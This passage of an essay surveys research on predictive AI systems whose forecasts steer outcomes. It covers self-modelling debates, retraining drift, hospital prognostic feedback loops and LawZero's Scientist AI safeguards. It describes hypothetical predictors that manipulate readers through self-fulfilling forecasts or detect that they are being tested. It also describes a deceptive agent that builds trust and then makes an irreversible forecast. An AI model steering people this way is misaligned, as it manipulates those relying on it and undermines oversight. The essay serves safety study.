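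Maxwell first replied that training data are rarely about the model or the algorithm that trains it, so there is usually nothing to share. Hubinger answered that a predictor with no data about itself would have no reason to model itself, with or without an ego. His argument applies only where such data exist. Maxwell's reply was stronger in 2019 than it is now, because the internet now contains far more descriptions of language models and text they wrote.

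Maxwell then asked where the second copy was. He thought of learning as finding a short description of a dataset, and the predictor's machinery is not in the dataset. He suggested that, by Hubinger's logic, a zip program should be able to compress its own source code into very few bytes because it "already knows about itself". Hubinger replied that training favours short descriptions of the model, and the model contains both copies. In GPT-2, engineers specified only the general layout of the network, a transformer, and everything about how to predict the next word came from training.

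Hubinger has the stronger argument in this exchange. Programmers fix a zip program's method before anyone runs it on a file, whereas training puts a network's method of prediction and its knowledge of the world into the same set of weights. The method and the knowledge could share some of those weights, which would make the network simpler.

Maxwell and Hubinger also argued about human beings. Maxwell pointed out that people who meditate or take psychedelic drugs sometimes report losing their sense of self. He took this to suggest that the ego is a product of evolution and that thinking doesn't require it. Hubinger noted that people have good models of themselves even though they have poor models of their brains. Maxwell had used a neuroscientist as an example of someone who learns about brains from the outside. Hubinger replied that a neuroscientist pursues goals in the world and is a strange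 example to use for a safe predictor.

In his best reply, Maxwell agreed that a network would find it very easy to predict its own predictions, but denied that this would make it aware of itself as an entity. Someone who keeps seeing staplers around an office can save effort by assuming that they all work alike. To conclude that there is only one stapler, which people keep moving, they must also notice the stapler as an object each time. A predictor may never notice its own machinery as an object. Hubinger answered that a network that understands its own predictive process, and so its own output, has no reason to store that information again. Maxwell asked whether they now agreed, and Hubinger said that they did not.

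To establish his view, Hubinger would have to show that a predictor that reuses its own machinery to predict a system will come to recognise that system as itself. Such reuse takes little computation and can help predict anything that works similarly, including last year's version of the system or a competitor that learned from the same data. A predictor could use the same method for itself and these other systems without identifying any of them as itself.

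He would also have to show that the network can reuse its machinery when it needs to. If the task is to continue a text that the system itself wrote, reuse takes no extra computation, because the ordinary prediction is already the answer. The launch is harder because the predictor needs the forecaster's number partway through its work, to calculate how the retailers will respond. A standard transformer passes information through its layers once, in order, so a middle layer can't run the whole network and wait for the result. The system would have to either write down a draft forecast and read it back, as models that reason in text can do, or use a smaller copy of the machinery, which would bring back some of the duplication.

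Suppose a predictor reads a certain machine's published forecasts and finds that its own machinery reproduces them exactly, year after year. Maxwell would also have to explain why a system that is very good at finding patterns would draw no conclusion from this one.

### Working out who wrote the text

Language models have another reason to learn about AI systems, because they have to infer who wrote a text in order to predict it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a large language model as a predictor that observes the world through a "camera", meaning the whole procedure that turns events into training text, from people writing on the internet to software collecting and filtering the pages. To continue a text well, the model has to infer the situation that produced it, including its author.

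The author of a text is increasingly likely to be an AI. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to finding the record of an exceptionally strong chess game. In 1990, the most likely explanation was two exceptional human players, but by 2022 it was almost certainly a computer.

The same reasoning applies to prose. Suppose AI systems write 1% of the articles on some subject, and a passage has features that are fifty times as common in AI writing as in human writing. The chance that an AI wrote the passage is then about one in three. If AI systems write 10% of the articles, the same features raise the chance to 85%. A request for work better than people normally produce raises the chance further.

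Hubinger and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, complete a sentence naming the author of an article it had written about the future of AI. When the sentence came at the end of the article, the model named "an AI writer". When it came straight after the title, the model named "Sophia". They caution that the model's later training may have inclined it to call itself an AI, and a single sample proves little in any case.

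A predictor that recognizes a text as AI-written needs a further step to conclude that it wrote the text itself. It might reach that conclusion because it knows that it generated the text, or because its own authorship is the most likely explanation of what it sees. A language model has many opportunities to do so during a long answer, because it takes each word it has written as input for the next, and everything after the user's prompt is its own work.

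Whether a predictor detects that a text is its own output depends on whether it is better at recognizing genuine text than at producing it. If its output were indistinguishable from genuine text, there would be nothing to detect. Hubinger and colleagues expect recognition to be easier, because some things are much easier to check than to make. For example, a computer can easily check whether two large primes multiply to a given number, but finding those primes from the number alone can be extremely hard. A predictor could therefore detect that a text lacks something genuine text would contain, even if it could not have supplied the missing part.

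If a predictor concludes that it is predicting itself, whatever it writes is a correct prediction of what it would write. In the notation of the launch example, f(p) = p for every p, so every forecast is a fixed point and accuracy provides no basis for choosing among them. Hubinger and colleagues regard this mainly as a commercial problem, which companies will have to fix because a model in that state is useless for almost anything. They worry more about a predictor that starts to model how its predictions affect the world, because a product with that flaw might still sell.

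The predictor may also realize that somebody is asking it a question. If its input describes a wildly improbable event, the likelier explanation may be that someone is testing a language model. Developers could try to disguise their questions with realistic dates and web addresses, but Hubinger and colleagues doubt this would work, again because such details are easier to check than to fake. They would prefer a model that knows it is a model answering a question and still reports what its camera would most likely show. They think training could plausibly produce such a model, though they are quite uncertain.

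Training on a fixed archive seems to put fairly weak pressure on a model to develop full self-recognition. The model reads only text from the archive, so it never has to continue its own writing. Learning to spot AI text in general can improve its predictions a lot, but learning to tell its own style from that of a closely related model improves them very little. If it later concludes that a text is its own, it will be drawing on knowledge it acquired for other purposes, and training on the archive will have neither rewarded nor corrected that conclusion.

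### What remains when exact self-simulation is impossible

Maxwell's predictor, which simulates a predictor that simulates another, might suggest that a predictor cannot know itself. A complete self-simulation is indeed impossible. Suppose a predictor takes T steps to reach its forecast, and part of that work is running an exact copy of itself to the end. The copy also takes T steps, and the rest of the work takes at least one more, so T would have to be at least T + 1, which is impossible for any finite number.

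A program can contain its own source code, and Byrnes imagined the self-unaware oracle reading its code as it would read anything else. The obstacle is that the oracle can't run all of that code before it has finished running, but several shortcuts avoid the need to.

One option is for the predictor to notice that every layer of the simulation does the same thing. It could then go straight to the launch's fixed point, 0.6, without simulating anybody. Maxwell's post lists as an open question what would happen if a predictor noticed and exploited the structure its calculation shares with the simulated one.

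A predictor can also rely on habit to guess its own forecasts. Maxwell argued that it would need time travel to know its forecast before making it. Demski replied that it might become fairly predictable to itself and make good but imperfect guesses about what it would announce. Those guesses would become less detailed if its forecasts were changing quickly, or if it began to anticipate its own changes and so made them sooner.

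A commenter called Bunthut described a shortcut in which the predictor has a very crude idea of itself that happens to be self-confirming. Suppose it believes that the metal box on its owner's desk always gives the self-fulfilling answer that leads to the most paperclips. The owner asks how likely it is that some digital records will survive for a hundred years. That depends on how carefully the owner looks after them, which depends on the box's answer. The predictor reasons that a low probability would lead the owner to keep paper records, which need paperclips, so the box will give the lowest probability that would be accurate once announced. Given that announcement, the low probability is correct, so the predictor reports it. The predictor is itself the box, so its belief about the box was accurate because it acted on that belief.

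This predictor has no interest in paperclips and doesn't know that it is the box. Something similar could happen with a launch whose reaction function had fixed points at 0.2 and 0.9. A predictor that believed the well-known forecaster was always pessimistic would announce 0.2, and the launch would then have an 80% chance of failing. It is unclear where such a belief would come from, but a few pessimistic forecasts early on might be enough. Once the predictor held this belief, none of its later forecasts would be evidence against it.

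A predictor can foresee its influence with only a rough idea of what it will announce and how readers will respond, so the impossibility of exact self-simulation gives little protection. It can also choose a forecast for its effects without predicting its own announcement. It can consider 0.1, 0.2 and so on, work out what the retailers would do on hearing each number, and print the one with the best result. A chess engine likewise compares moves without first predicting which one it will make.

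### Three grades of self-knowledge

A predictor can know that a certain forecaster exists and that retailers read its numbers. It can also know that it is that forecaster, and it can use this knowledge when it chooses what to announce. The results for the launch, with the original reaction function, might be as follows.

| Self-knowledge | What the predictor announces | True chance of success |
|---|---|---|
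| Knows that the forecaster exists | 0.55, after guessing that the forecaster will say 0.5 | 0.575 |
| Knows that it is the forecaster, but doesn't use this | 0.5, the chance with no forecast, although it knows that announcing 0.5 will raise the chance to 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Uses this to be accurate | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Uses this to get a 0.7 chance of success | 0.8 | 0.7 |

A capable predictor will very likely know about influential forecasters, including itself, because that knowledge helps it make predictions. The case that it will recognize that one of those forecasters is itself is weaker, and rests mostly on its ability to work out where a text came from. That case is still strong enough that developers shouldn't count on a predictor remaining ignorant of what it is.

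A predictor that recognizes itself may still not use that knowledge in its forecasts. An economist at a central bank may know that an official forecast moves the market and still report the figure that would hold if nobody published one, because the bank asked for that figure. A predictor would account for its own influence only if something favoured answers that are accurate after people have read them. Training on the outcomes of live forecasts, as in Finnveden's objection to Maxwell, might do this. A predictor that already recognized itself would need less of this training than one that first had to discover that it was making forecasts.

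## The view that predictions can steer outcomes with no self-model at all

Other researchers think it is a mistake to focus on whether a predictor will recognise itself. A forecast can move events closer to what it predicted even if the predictor has no model of itself. If later forecasts are based on those events, many small effects can add up to a large one.

### Kosoy's two-outcome model

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, gave a very simple version of the argument in a comment on Maxwell's post. In each round, a predictor forecasts which of two outcomes, A or B, will happen. If it announces A, then A happens 99% of the time. If it announces B, then B always happens. The predictor's model treats every round as an independent toss of the same biased coin, and the predictor estimates only the bias. Because its world model is that single number, it cannot represent the predictor or its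 influence.

Kosoy's predictor announces an outcome drawn at random according to its current beliefs, rather than a probability. If it gives B a 70% chance, it announces B in 70% of rounds. Kosoy thought this the most sensible design for long outputs, such as the next US president's inauguration speech. Nobody could list a probability for every possible speech, and the most probable speech might be very atypical. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of a hundred tosses is a hundred heads, which almost never happens.

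Suppose the predictor announces B with frequency b. Then B happens in all of those rounds and in 1% of the others, so it occurs with frequency

b + 0.01(1 − b),

which is higher than b unless b is already 1. The predictor sees slightly more Bs than it expected and raises its estimate. It then announces B more often, which produces still more Bs. Kosoy's proof sketch uses this to show that the predictor can't settle at any frequency below 1, as long as it starts out giving some probability to every range of possible biases.

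How fast this happens depends on what the predictor does with old data. Suppose each round is a large batch of forecasts, and developers retrain the predictor on the latest batch alone. The share of forecasts that say A then shrinks by 1% per round. Starting from 0.5, the frequency of B after n rounds is

b = 1 − 0.5 × 0.99ⁿ,

which is about 0.82 after 100 rounds and 0.98 after 300. A predictor that gives equal weight to its whole history moves far more slowly, because each new result counts for less than the one before. On average, its history would have to become about 2¹⁰⁰ times longer, a factor of roughly 10³⁰, before the share of A halved. Kosoy's result still holds for that predictor, but the drift would be too slow to matter to anyone.

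### Retraining on the launch

The launch predictor publishes a probability, and it drifts too. Suppose it forecasts a large batch of similar launches, and developers then retrain it on the results. At first it announces 0.5, the success rate without a forecast. Retailers read this, and 55% of the launches succeed. The retrained predictor announces 0.55, and 57.5% succeed. Its forecasts run

0.5, 0.55, 0.575, 0.5875, …

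and approach 0.6, the fixed point. The same numbers came up when Maxwell's predictor simulated one forecaster inside another, but this predictor simulates nobody. Each retraining just teaches it the latest success rate. The remaining gap halves every time, so seven retrainings bring it within a tenth of a percentage point.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when retraining converges like this. They call a model performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that its own deployment produces. Write D(θ) for the distribution of outcomes when people use a model with parameters θ, and ℓ for the loss, which measures error. A stable model satisfies

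θ_PS = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_PS).

The deployed model determines the data, and the minimisation then treats those data as fixed. Retraining a stable model returns the same model. In the launch example, the stable forecast is 0.6.

Their main theorem is that retraining converges to a unique stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε limits how far the data can shift when the model changes, γ sets a minimum on how sharply the loss curves, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. For the launch, ε is the slope of the reaction function, 0.5, so the theorem's bound equals the halving seen above. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that convergence is no longer guaranteed if any of the assumptions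 fails.

Stronger reactions can have much worse results. Suppose depositors are so nervous that each point added to a forecast of a bank's failure adds two points to the true chance, and that 10% is a fixed point. The reaction function is then f(p) = 2p − 0.1, limited to values from 0 to 1. A predictor that starts at 11% announces 12%, 14%, 18%, 26%, 42%, 74% and then 100% after successive retrainings. If it starts at 9%, it announces 8%, 6%, 2% and then 0%. A difference of two percentage points in the first forecast therefore determines whether banks like this one eventually always fail or never do, and the predictor's final forecasts are correct in both cases.

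In other cases retraining never settles. Fybish and Susnjak describe hospital models that forecast which patients will soon be readmitted (*When Predictions Shape Reality*, 2025). A high-risk forecast prompts extra care, which may prevent the readmission. In an extreme hypothetical version, staff step in whenever the forecast is at least 50% and always succeed, while every other patient is readmitted. The retrained model's forecast then alternates between 0% and 100% forever, because no forecast is correct once staff have responded to it. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such sudden changes in outcome at a threshold are common in practice, since decision-makers often act when a prediction crosses one.

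These results help with the disagreement between Maxwell and Finnveden over live training. Maxwell pointed out that gradient descent doesn't simulate how a forecast will change the next batch of data. Perdomo and colleagues showed that it doesn't have to, by proving a similar theorem, under a stricter condition, for a model that takes one small gradient step per batch and treats the data as fixed each time. Finnveden suggested an even cruder learner that changes itself at random after each forecast, with larger changes after larger errors. Such a learner would keep changing until it found forecasts that come true, and would then change very little.

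### Belief in a forecaster that is always right

A predictor can reach a fixed point over many rounds of retraining, but it can also reach one within a single answer. Maxwell had doubted that this would happen without special code, but the follow-up post described a way it could. Suppose the predictor has learned of a forecaster whose methods are unknown but whose predictions always seem to come true. This superpredictor could be another machine or the predictor itself, known only from the outside. Suppose also that the predictor drafts a story about the future and revises it until the parts agree.

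In the predictor's first draft of the launch story, the superpredictor announces a 0.5 chance of success, the retailers respond, and the chance becomes 0.55. This error doesn't fit the superpredictor's reputation, so the predictor changes the announcement to 0.55. That changes what the retailers do, and the revisions continue until the announced chance and the resulting chance are both 0.6. The predictor reaches this fixed point just by making the story consistent, because an infallible forecaster's announcement has to match the chance that results from it.

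A predictor with no model of itself can still steer outcomes. For example, two machines might each have a full model of the other but none of themselves. If the first predicts that an important official will consult the second and act on its answer, it has to include that answer in its story of the future, and the answer has to come true. Maxwell also considered beam search, a method that extends many candidate stories at once and discards the least plausible. If a million stories give the second machine a million different answers, the search discards every story in which the machine turns out to be wrong, leaving only self-fulfilling prophecies.

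Maxwell realised that this wouldn't always happen. Correcting the forecast can make the rest of the story less plausible, and correcting the rest can spoil the forecast, so a search that makes one small improvement at a time may get stuck. The predictor must also be able to revise earlier parts of its story, which a program can do if it reasons through several drafts but not if it writes straight from beginning to end.

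When there are several fixed points, consistency doesn't determine which one the predictor will choose. Bunthut's metal box scenario, which won the prize Maxwell offered for a clear account of what could go wrong, shows how a belief about the forecaster's character can determine the choice. The predictor gives its owner's digital records a low chance of survival because worried owners keep paper records and it expects the box to favour paperclips.

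Now suppose habits change, so that worried owners buy extra hard drives and confident ones print everything. The predictor would work out that the box will now give the highest self-fulfilling probability, and would give the same answer. It would keep paperclip use as high as the available fixed points allow, whatever the owners' habits. This counts as steering under the robustness test, even though the search for paperclips takes place only inside the predictor's model of the box.

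### A predictor and an obedient user

Demski gave a more ordinary example in the same discussion. A person often asks a predictor what they will do next, and tends to do what it says if they can see how, which makes their behaviour more regular. The predictor learns the new pattern, especially which predictions work well as suggestions, and the person becomes more regular still. Demski concluded that the predictor and the person together carry out an optimization, even though the learning algorithm isn't searching for fixed points.

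This is Kosoy's model with a person in place of the coin. Suppose the user always obeys a forecast of "you will stay in tonight", but obeys "you will go for a run" only 90% of the time and otherwise stays in. The predictor starts by making each forecast half the time, and developers retrain it on each new batch of outcomes. After twenty retrainings, it will forecast "stay in" about 94% of the time. If the user obeyed both forecasts equally well, retraining would not favour either one. So the forecasts and the user's behaviour drift towards whatever the user finds easiest to obey, which may not be what the user would have chosen.

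Demski added that a predictor might partly predict this process and skip ahead to its end point. The convergence would then happen inside the predictor's computation instead of over months of use, so Demski called the line between searching for a fixed point and stumbling on one "blurry".

### Forecasts of death

Hospitals provide some of the best real-world evidence on self-fulfilling forecasts. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) begins with a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to dying patients because of its side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing, and then treats only the patients with better forecasts. Patients with fast-growing tumours usually die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing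 tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so these are the patients the treatment was helping most.

The model's accuracy scores can improve as a result. Suppose the two groups are the same size and that, with treatment, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing ones survive for six months. Without treatment, 20% of the second group do. AUC, a standard score, measures how often a model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. It rises from 0.60 to 0.71 when the centre starts using the model, because half of the patients in the second group who would have survived with treatment now die.

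In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that harmful policies could raise AUC by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects. They also proved, for a simplified setting, that if a model's probabilities are correct both before and after doctors start using it, then using it made no difference to patients, because treatments either stayed the same or changed only where treatment had no effect. A useful forecast of heart attacks should therefore become less accurate once doctors use it, because they will prevent some of them.

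Records from real patients suggest that something similar happens with the ICH score, a scale from 0 to 6 for bleeding inside the brain. Doctors add up points for the patient's age and level of consciousness and for the size and position of the bleeding. *The critical care management of spontaneous intracranial hemorrhage* lists the 30-day death rate for a score of 5 or 6 as 100%. *Association of the ICH Score With Withdrawal of Life‐Sustaining Treatment* (Massad, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) covers 12,426 patients in Florida's stroke registry between 2013 and 2022. Hospitals withdrew life-sustaining treatment from 12.7% of patients with scores of 0 to 2, 58.3% of those with scores of 3 or 4, and 72.8% of those with scores of 5 or 6. Half of all patients in the highest group had treatment withdrawn within 48 hours, although guidelines advise against such early decisions.

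Of the patients who died in hospital, 73.1% were recorded as having had treatment withdrawn. Most of the deaths that seem to confirm the score therefore involved a decision that the score may have influenced. The registry can't show how often it did, because worse bleeding leads to both a higher score and more withdrawals, and the records don't include what patients' families wanted.

*Full medical support for intracerebral hemorrhage* tested whether fewer patients would die than the score predicted if doctors avoided new do-not-resuscitate orders for the first five days. Among the 109 patients enrolled at five hospitals, the death rate was substantially lower than predicted. The study had no randomized comparison group, but its result is what one would expect if the score's predictions had been partly causing the deaths.

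Doctors' own forecasts raise the same problem. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) had 38 experts review 1,431 patients who died after withdrawal of life support or from worsening illness. In 913 cases, at least one expert thought the patient would have had at least a 1% chance of recovery with continued treatment. In only 227 of those cases did all the experts who reviewed the case think so. The doctors' pessimism was probably right for most of these patients, but nobody can check whether it was right for any particular patient.

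King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, argue that self-fulfilling forecasts are especially troubling because they hide mistakes from both people and machines, whereas a mistaken forecast normally produces an error that somebody can notice. Retraining can then make the mistake permanent. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for certain transplant patients, so they don't get ECMO, and they die. The retrained model predicts 0% for the next such patients. If ECMO later improved enough to save 30% of them, a forecast of either 0% or 30% would come true, but the model would never receive data supporting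 the 30% forecast.

### The robustness test with and without retraining

The robustness test is whether a system still brings about the same result when circumstances change. For the launch, the answer depends on whether the system being tested is the predictor alone or the predictor together with its retraining. Suppose the forecast has settled at 0.6, and then either a fault makes the predictor announce 0.8 or the retailers become more cautious, which lowers the reaction function to 0.2 + 0.5p.

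| Change | Frozen predictor: forecast, then true chance | Retrained predictor, eventually |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6, then 0.6 | 0.6, then 0.6 |
| A fault raises the forecast | 0.8, then 0.7 | 0.6, then 0.6 |
| The retailers become cautious | 0.6, then 0.5 | 0.4, then 0.4 |

The frozen predictor corrects nothing. With retraining, the system recovers from the fault, much as a thermostat restores a room's temperature after someone opens a window, and the launch's chance of success returns to 0.6. But when the retailers become cautious, retraining lowers the forecast, which makes the launch less likely to succeed. Retraining reliably brings the forecast and the outcome back into agreement, but it doesn't keep the chance of success at any particular level.

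### Whether drift counts as steering

One reply to this argument is that drift towards a fixed point influences the world without serving a goal. When Finnveden described training as a search for a model that earns a lot of reward, Maxwell answered that gradient descent only looks for parameters that reduce the error on a dataset, which is "Selection, not control." Retraining scores all the candidates for the next model on the same past results. No candidate scores better because of the effects that announcing its own forecasts would have, so retraining does not select forecasts for their effects.

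The mathematics supports this reply, because a process that optimized for accuracy would often settle at a different point. If Kosoy's model is changed so that announcing A makes A happen 98% of the time and announcing B makes B happen 99% of the time, the most accurate policy is always to announce B. But the drift stops when the predictor announces B two-thirds of the time. The launch forecast also settles at 0.6, although always announcing 1 would give a lower average squared error (0.20 instead of 0.24). *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem in which retraining converges to the model with the highest possible error when the model's effects on the data are included.

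Still, the reply doesn't refute Kosoy's model. In that model, the predictor comes to announce B because announcing B makes B happen more reliably than announcing A makes A happen. This is a weak kind of selection for an effect, and like evolution it needs no self-model. It can favour forecasts that make themselves true, but it can't trade a loss now for a gain later, or keep producing a particular outcome when readers start to react differently. "Steering" seems too strong a word for most of this drift, though a bank failure caused by it would harm depositors just as much.

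Kosoy also described how a goal could enter the process. A predictor with a rich enough set of hypotheses might include some that are intelligent agents. Such an agent could predict correctly for a long time to gain weight in the predictor, and then make one forecast designed to have irreversible effects. If that forecast turned out false, the agent would lose weight, perhaps too late. If the forecast fulfilled itself, the agent would gain even more influence. The two-outcome predictor is too simple to contain such an agent, and Kosoy offered no evidence that a trained network would contain one.

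Developers can stop the retraining drift by freezing the predictor or by training it only on results that its forecasts could not have affected. Neither measure rules out the metal box or the belief in an infallible forecaster, because a frozen predictor that already has such a belief can find a self-fulfilling answer to its first question.

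## The view that a predictor may foresee its influence if training never rewards it

Freezing a predictor stops it from drifting, but developers still have to decide how it should treat its own influence. A predictor that ignores its readers will be wrong about anything they react to, but one that takes them into account might learn to steer them. LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, wants a predictor that fully models its own influence, and aims to make it safe by never rewarding it in training for the effects of its answers.

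LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil at the World Cup and also tries to forecast the results. The player can be right by predicting a defeat and then throwing the match. Every professional knows how to lose, but that knowledge becomes a problem when the player is rewarded for forecasts that come true. If the reward depended only on how well the player explained past matches, throwing the next one would earn nothing.

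AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero in June 2025 to build a system called Scientist AI on this principle. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he attributes much of the recent misbehaviour of AI agents to trial-and-error training, after which a system keeps acting as if rewards were still coming. A team he led set out the formal argument for the alternative in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, released in the summer of 2026. The paper proves theorems about a design and reports no trained system.

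### A target fixed by the past

The predictor, Q, takes a statement y and some context x, and outputs the probability that y is true. Training pushes Q towards the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities someone would hold after starting from a neutral prior and taking correct account of all the evidence. The prior P₀ covers a vast range of causal models, each a program that specifies which facts bring about which others. Like AIXI, it can give shorter programs more weight. If Dₙ is the dataset, the target is

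Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

The training penalty reaches zero only when Q matches this target on every question. No computer could calculate the target exactly, so a real network would only approximate it.

A small version of the launch archive shows how a predictor can learn from old data alone that forecasts influence retailers. Suppose two causal models start out equally likely. In the first, retailers respond to forecasts, and a launch with a published forecast of p succeeds with probability 0.3 + 0.5p. In the second, retailers ignore forecasts, and every launch has a 0.5 chance of success. The archive holds ten launches with a published forecast of 0.9, eight of which succeeded. This record is about 6.4 times as likely under the first model, which raises that model's probability to about 0.86. The posterior chance of success for a new launch with a published forecast of 0.9 is therefore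 about 0.72.

Most of a real dataset would be text, which people write for their own purposes and often get wrong. LawZero addresses this with contextualization, which labels almost all text as something that somebody said, with its source and date. Only measurements, proofs and the outputs of programs enter as plain facts. "The Earth is flat" becomes a record that a certain society made this claim in a certain year, which is true even though the claim is false. Whether the Earth is flat remains a hidden variable, and the predictor must give it a probability while explaining why the society said so. Because the predictor has to explain the text, training gives it less incentive to imitate the text. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio argued that models trained to imitate human writing also absorb human goals such as self-preservation.

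### Answers as interventions

The predictor's world model includes a variable for every answer the system might release. To ask about an answer's effects, someone sets its variable from outside, which is written do(answer = q) in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

Setting an answer is different from observing one. If a well-informed forecaster announces 0.8 for a product launch, an observer can infer that the product is probably good. If somebody picks 0.8 by rolling dice, the number carries no information about the product, but retailers who don't know about the dice will still order more stock. The instruction do(answer = 0.8) sets the answer in the same way, so it can change what the predictor expects to happen next but not what it believes about the past.

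It also avoids the 0/0 problem, because a predictor that is certain it will announce 0.6 can work out what would happen if it announced 0.5 without dividing by the probability of that announcement, which is zero.

In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe training in which the predictor would estimate how likely an event would be if it answered q, even though it may in fact answer differently. Training would repeat this for various values of q. For the launch, the correct estimates are 0.55 when q is 0.5, 0.6 when q is 0.6, and 0.7 when q is 0.8. The predictor never practises choosing which q to release. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that evaluating such hypothetical answers accurately "remains an open problem". Bengio's team has also not yet fully incorporated the do-notation into its formal language.

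Two further rules keep the consequences of answers out of training. First, when training simulates a chain of events that includes a released answer, no correction may flow back through that answer into the predictor. Second, the current training run may not use real events that follow an answer's release. A later run may include them, but only as ordinary records in a larger dataset.

This later run need not restart the drift from 0.5 to 0.55 and beyond. The launch predictor drifted because it learned the latest success rate without connecting it to the forecast that retailers had read. A Scientist AI dataset would record both. If 60% of launches with a published forecast of 0.6 succeeded, the next predictor would learn how retailers respond to that forecast. This data would not change its estimate of 0.5 for a launch without a published forecast.

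All this assumes that the predictor gets cause and effect right. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critique of an earlier version of the proposal, argues that correlations in passive data fit several causal explanations, so a system that neither acts nor makes causal assumptions can't tell which is right. In the launch archive, high forecasts might correlate with success only because good products tend to get high forecasts and also succeed. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, since causes generally precede effects and people are usually right when they describe causes.

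For forecasts, Bengio's team suggests a more direct remedy, which is to set up small situations in which a forecast affects its own outcome and add the results to the dataset. For example, someone could publish random forecasts for a few hundred minor products and see how retailers respond. That would probably work for product launches, but nobody can start bank panics at random to learn how depositors behave, and an error about influence would do the most harm in forecasts of rare disasters.

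### Choosing which forecast to release

The predictor only answers questions. Ordinary code around it, called the scaffold, decides what to release. For the launch, the scaffold looks for a number that the predictor would still endorse after its publication:

q = Q(success | do(answer = q)).

It tries different values and settles on 0.6, the only number that comes back unchanged.

If the reaction function is continuous, at least one such number exists, as the economists Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon first showed. At a forecast of 0 the true chance can't be lower than the forecast, and at a forecast of 1 it can't be higher, so the two must be equal at some forecast from 0 to 1.

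A reaction function with a jump may have no solution. In the hypothetical hospital, staff prevent every readmission when the forecast is at least 50%, and every other patient comes back, so any published forecast is wrong. The scaffold can then release the forecast with the smallest error, which here is 50%. Staff prevent the readmission at that forecast, so it is still off by 50 percentage points.

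When there are several solutions, such as 0.2 and 0.9, the scaffold chooses between them by a written rule that people can audit, for example by preferring the one with the lower risk of harm. Whoever writes the rule decides which future the readers get, which is why *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles* favours answering with a set. LawZero's design still requires this choice, but makes it in code rather than in the network's weights, where nobody can read it.

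The scaffold may also release nothing. Designers specify a harmful event H, and a guardrail uses the predictor to compare the log-odds of H with and without the answer. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose that any official forecast about a certain bank would frighten depositors and raise its chance of failing from 5% to 60%. A forecast of 60% would be accurate once published, but publishing it would raise the log-odds of failure by 3.35, multiplying the odds by more than 28. If the designers set the threshold for this increase below 3.35, the scaffold withholds the forecast and returns "noprediction".

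This comparison assumes that silence is the safe option. Bengio's team notes that the threshold needs a separate analysis when silence is dangerous, as when a storm warning is withheld.

### Shuffling equally likely futures

A training process could favour certain consequences without any line of code mentioning them, so Bengio's team defines consequence-invariance through symmetry. For example, if someone will toss a fair coin after the dataset is complete, swapping heads and tails leaves the past unchanged and every future just as likely as before. A predictor would treat the swapped world the same way as the original unless it preferred one outcome, such as heads.

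In general, a shuffle σ is a reversible rearrangement of possible worlds that leaves the past alone and preserves the prior probabilities. A predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every shuffle,

Q(σy | σx) = Q(y | x).

The exact posterior passes this test because it depends only on the prior and the dataset, and a shuffle changes neither. A predictor that answers 0.3 to everything also passes, so disinterest doesn't imply accuracy. Half-trained networks will usually fail because their errors are asymmetric. The team therefore imposes the requirement on the training process, so that shuffling a predictor before an update must have the same effect as shuffling it afterwards.

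The paper's worked example is a random walk. A marker starts at 0 on a number line and moves left or right one step at a time. Before each step, the predictor publishes a probability q that the marker will move right. The marker then moves right with probability q, except that the true chance never falls below 1/4 or rises above 3/4. Every forecast from 1/4 to 3/4 is therefore a fixed point, and accuracy gives no reason to prefer one over another.

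A predictor could use this freedom to bring the marker to +5 by announcing 3/4 whenever the marker was to the left of +5 and 1/4 whenever it was to the right. The marker would move half a step toward +5 per tick on average and arrive after about ten ticks, and every forecast would be correct.

Now apply the shuffle that swaps left and right. It flips the random bits that decide each future step, and replaces every forecast q with 1 − q. Invariance under this shuffle requires

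Q(right | z) = 1 − Q(right | −z),

where z is the marker's position. If the predictor announces 3/4 at +3, it must announce 1/4 at −3, and at 0 it must announce exactly 1/2. The plan for reaching +5 breaks this rule, because it calls for 3/4 at all three positions.

Under this rule, an invariant predictor could still pull the marker towards +5 whenever it was on the right and towards −5 whenever it was on the left, leaving chance to decide between them. Bengio's team also acknowledges that the rule does not prevent steering towards a target at the point of symmetry. Zero is its own mirror image, so a predictor may announce 1/4 everywhere on the right, 3/4 everywhere on the left, and 1/2 at zero. The marker would then spend about 93% of its time within two steps of zero. With a constant forecast of 1/2, it would typically be about a hundred steps from zero after ten thousand ticks. If someone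 pushed the marker aside, the forecasts would bring it back, so this predictor meets the robustness test for steering while satisfying the symmetry condition.

A second example closes the gap by adding more symmetry. It bends the line into a ring and shifts the starting position by a random amount after training. All positions are now interchangeable, so an invariant predictor can't favour any of them.

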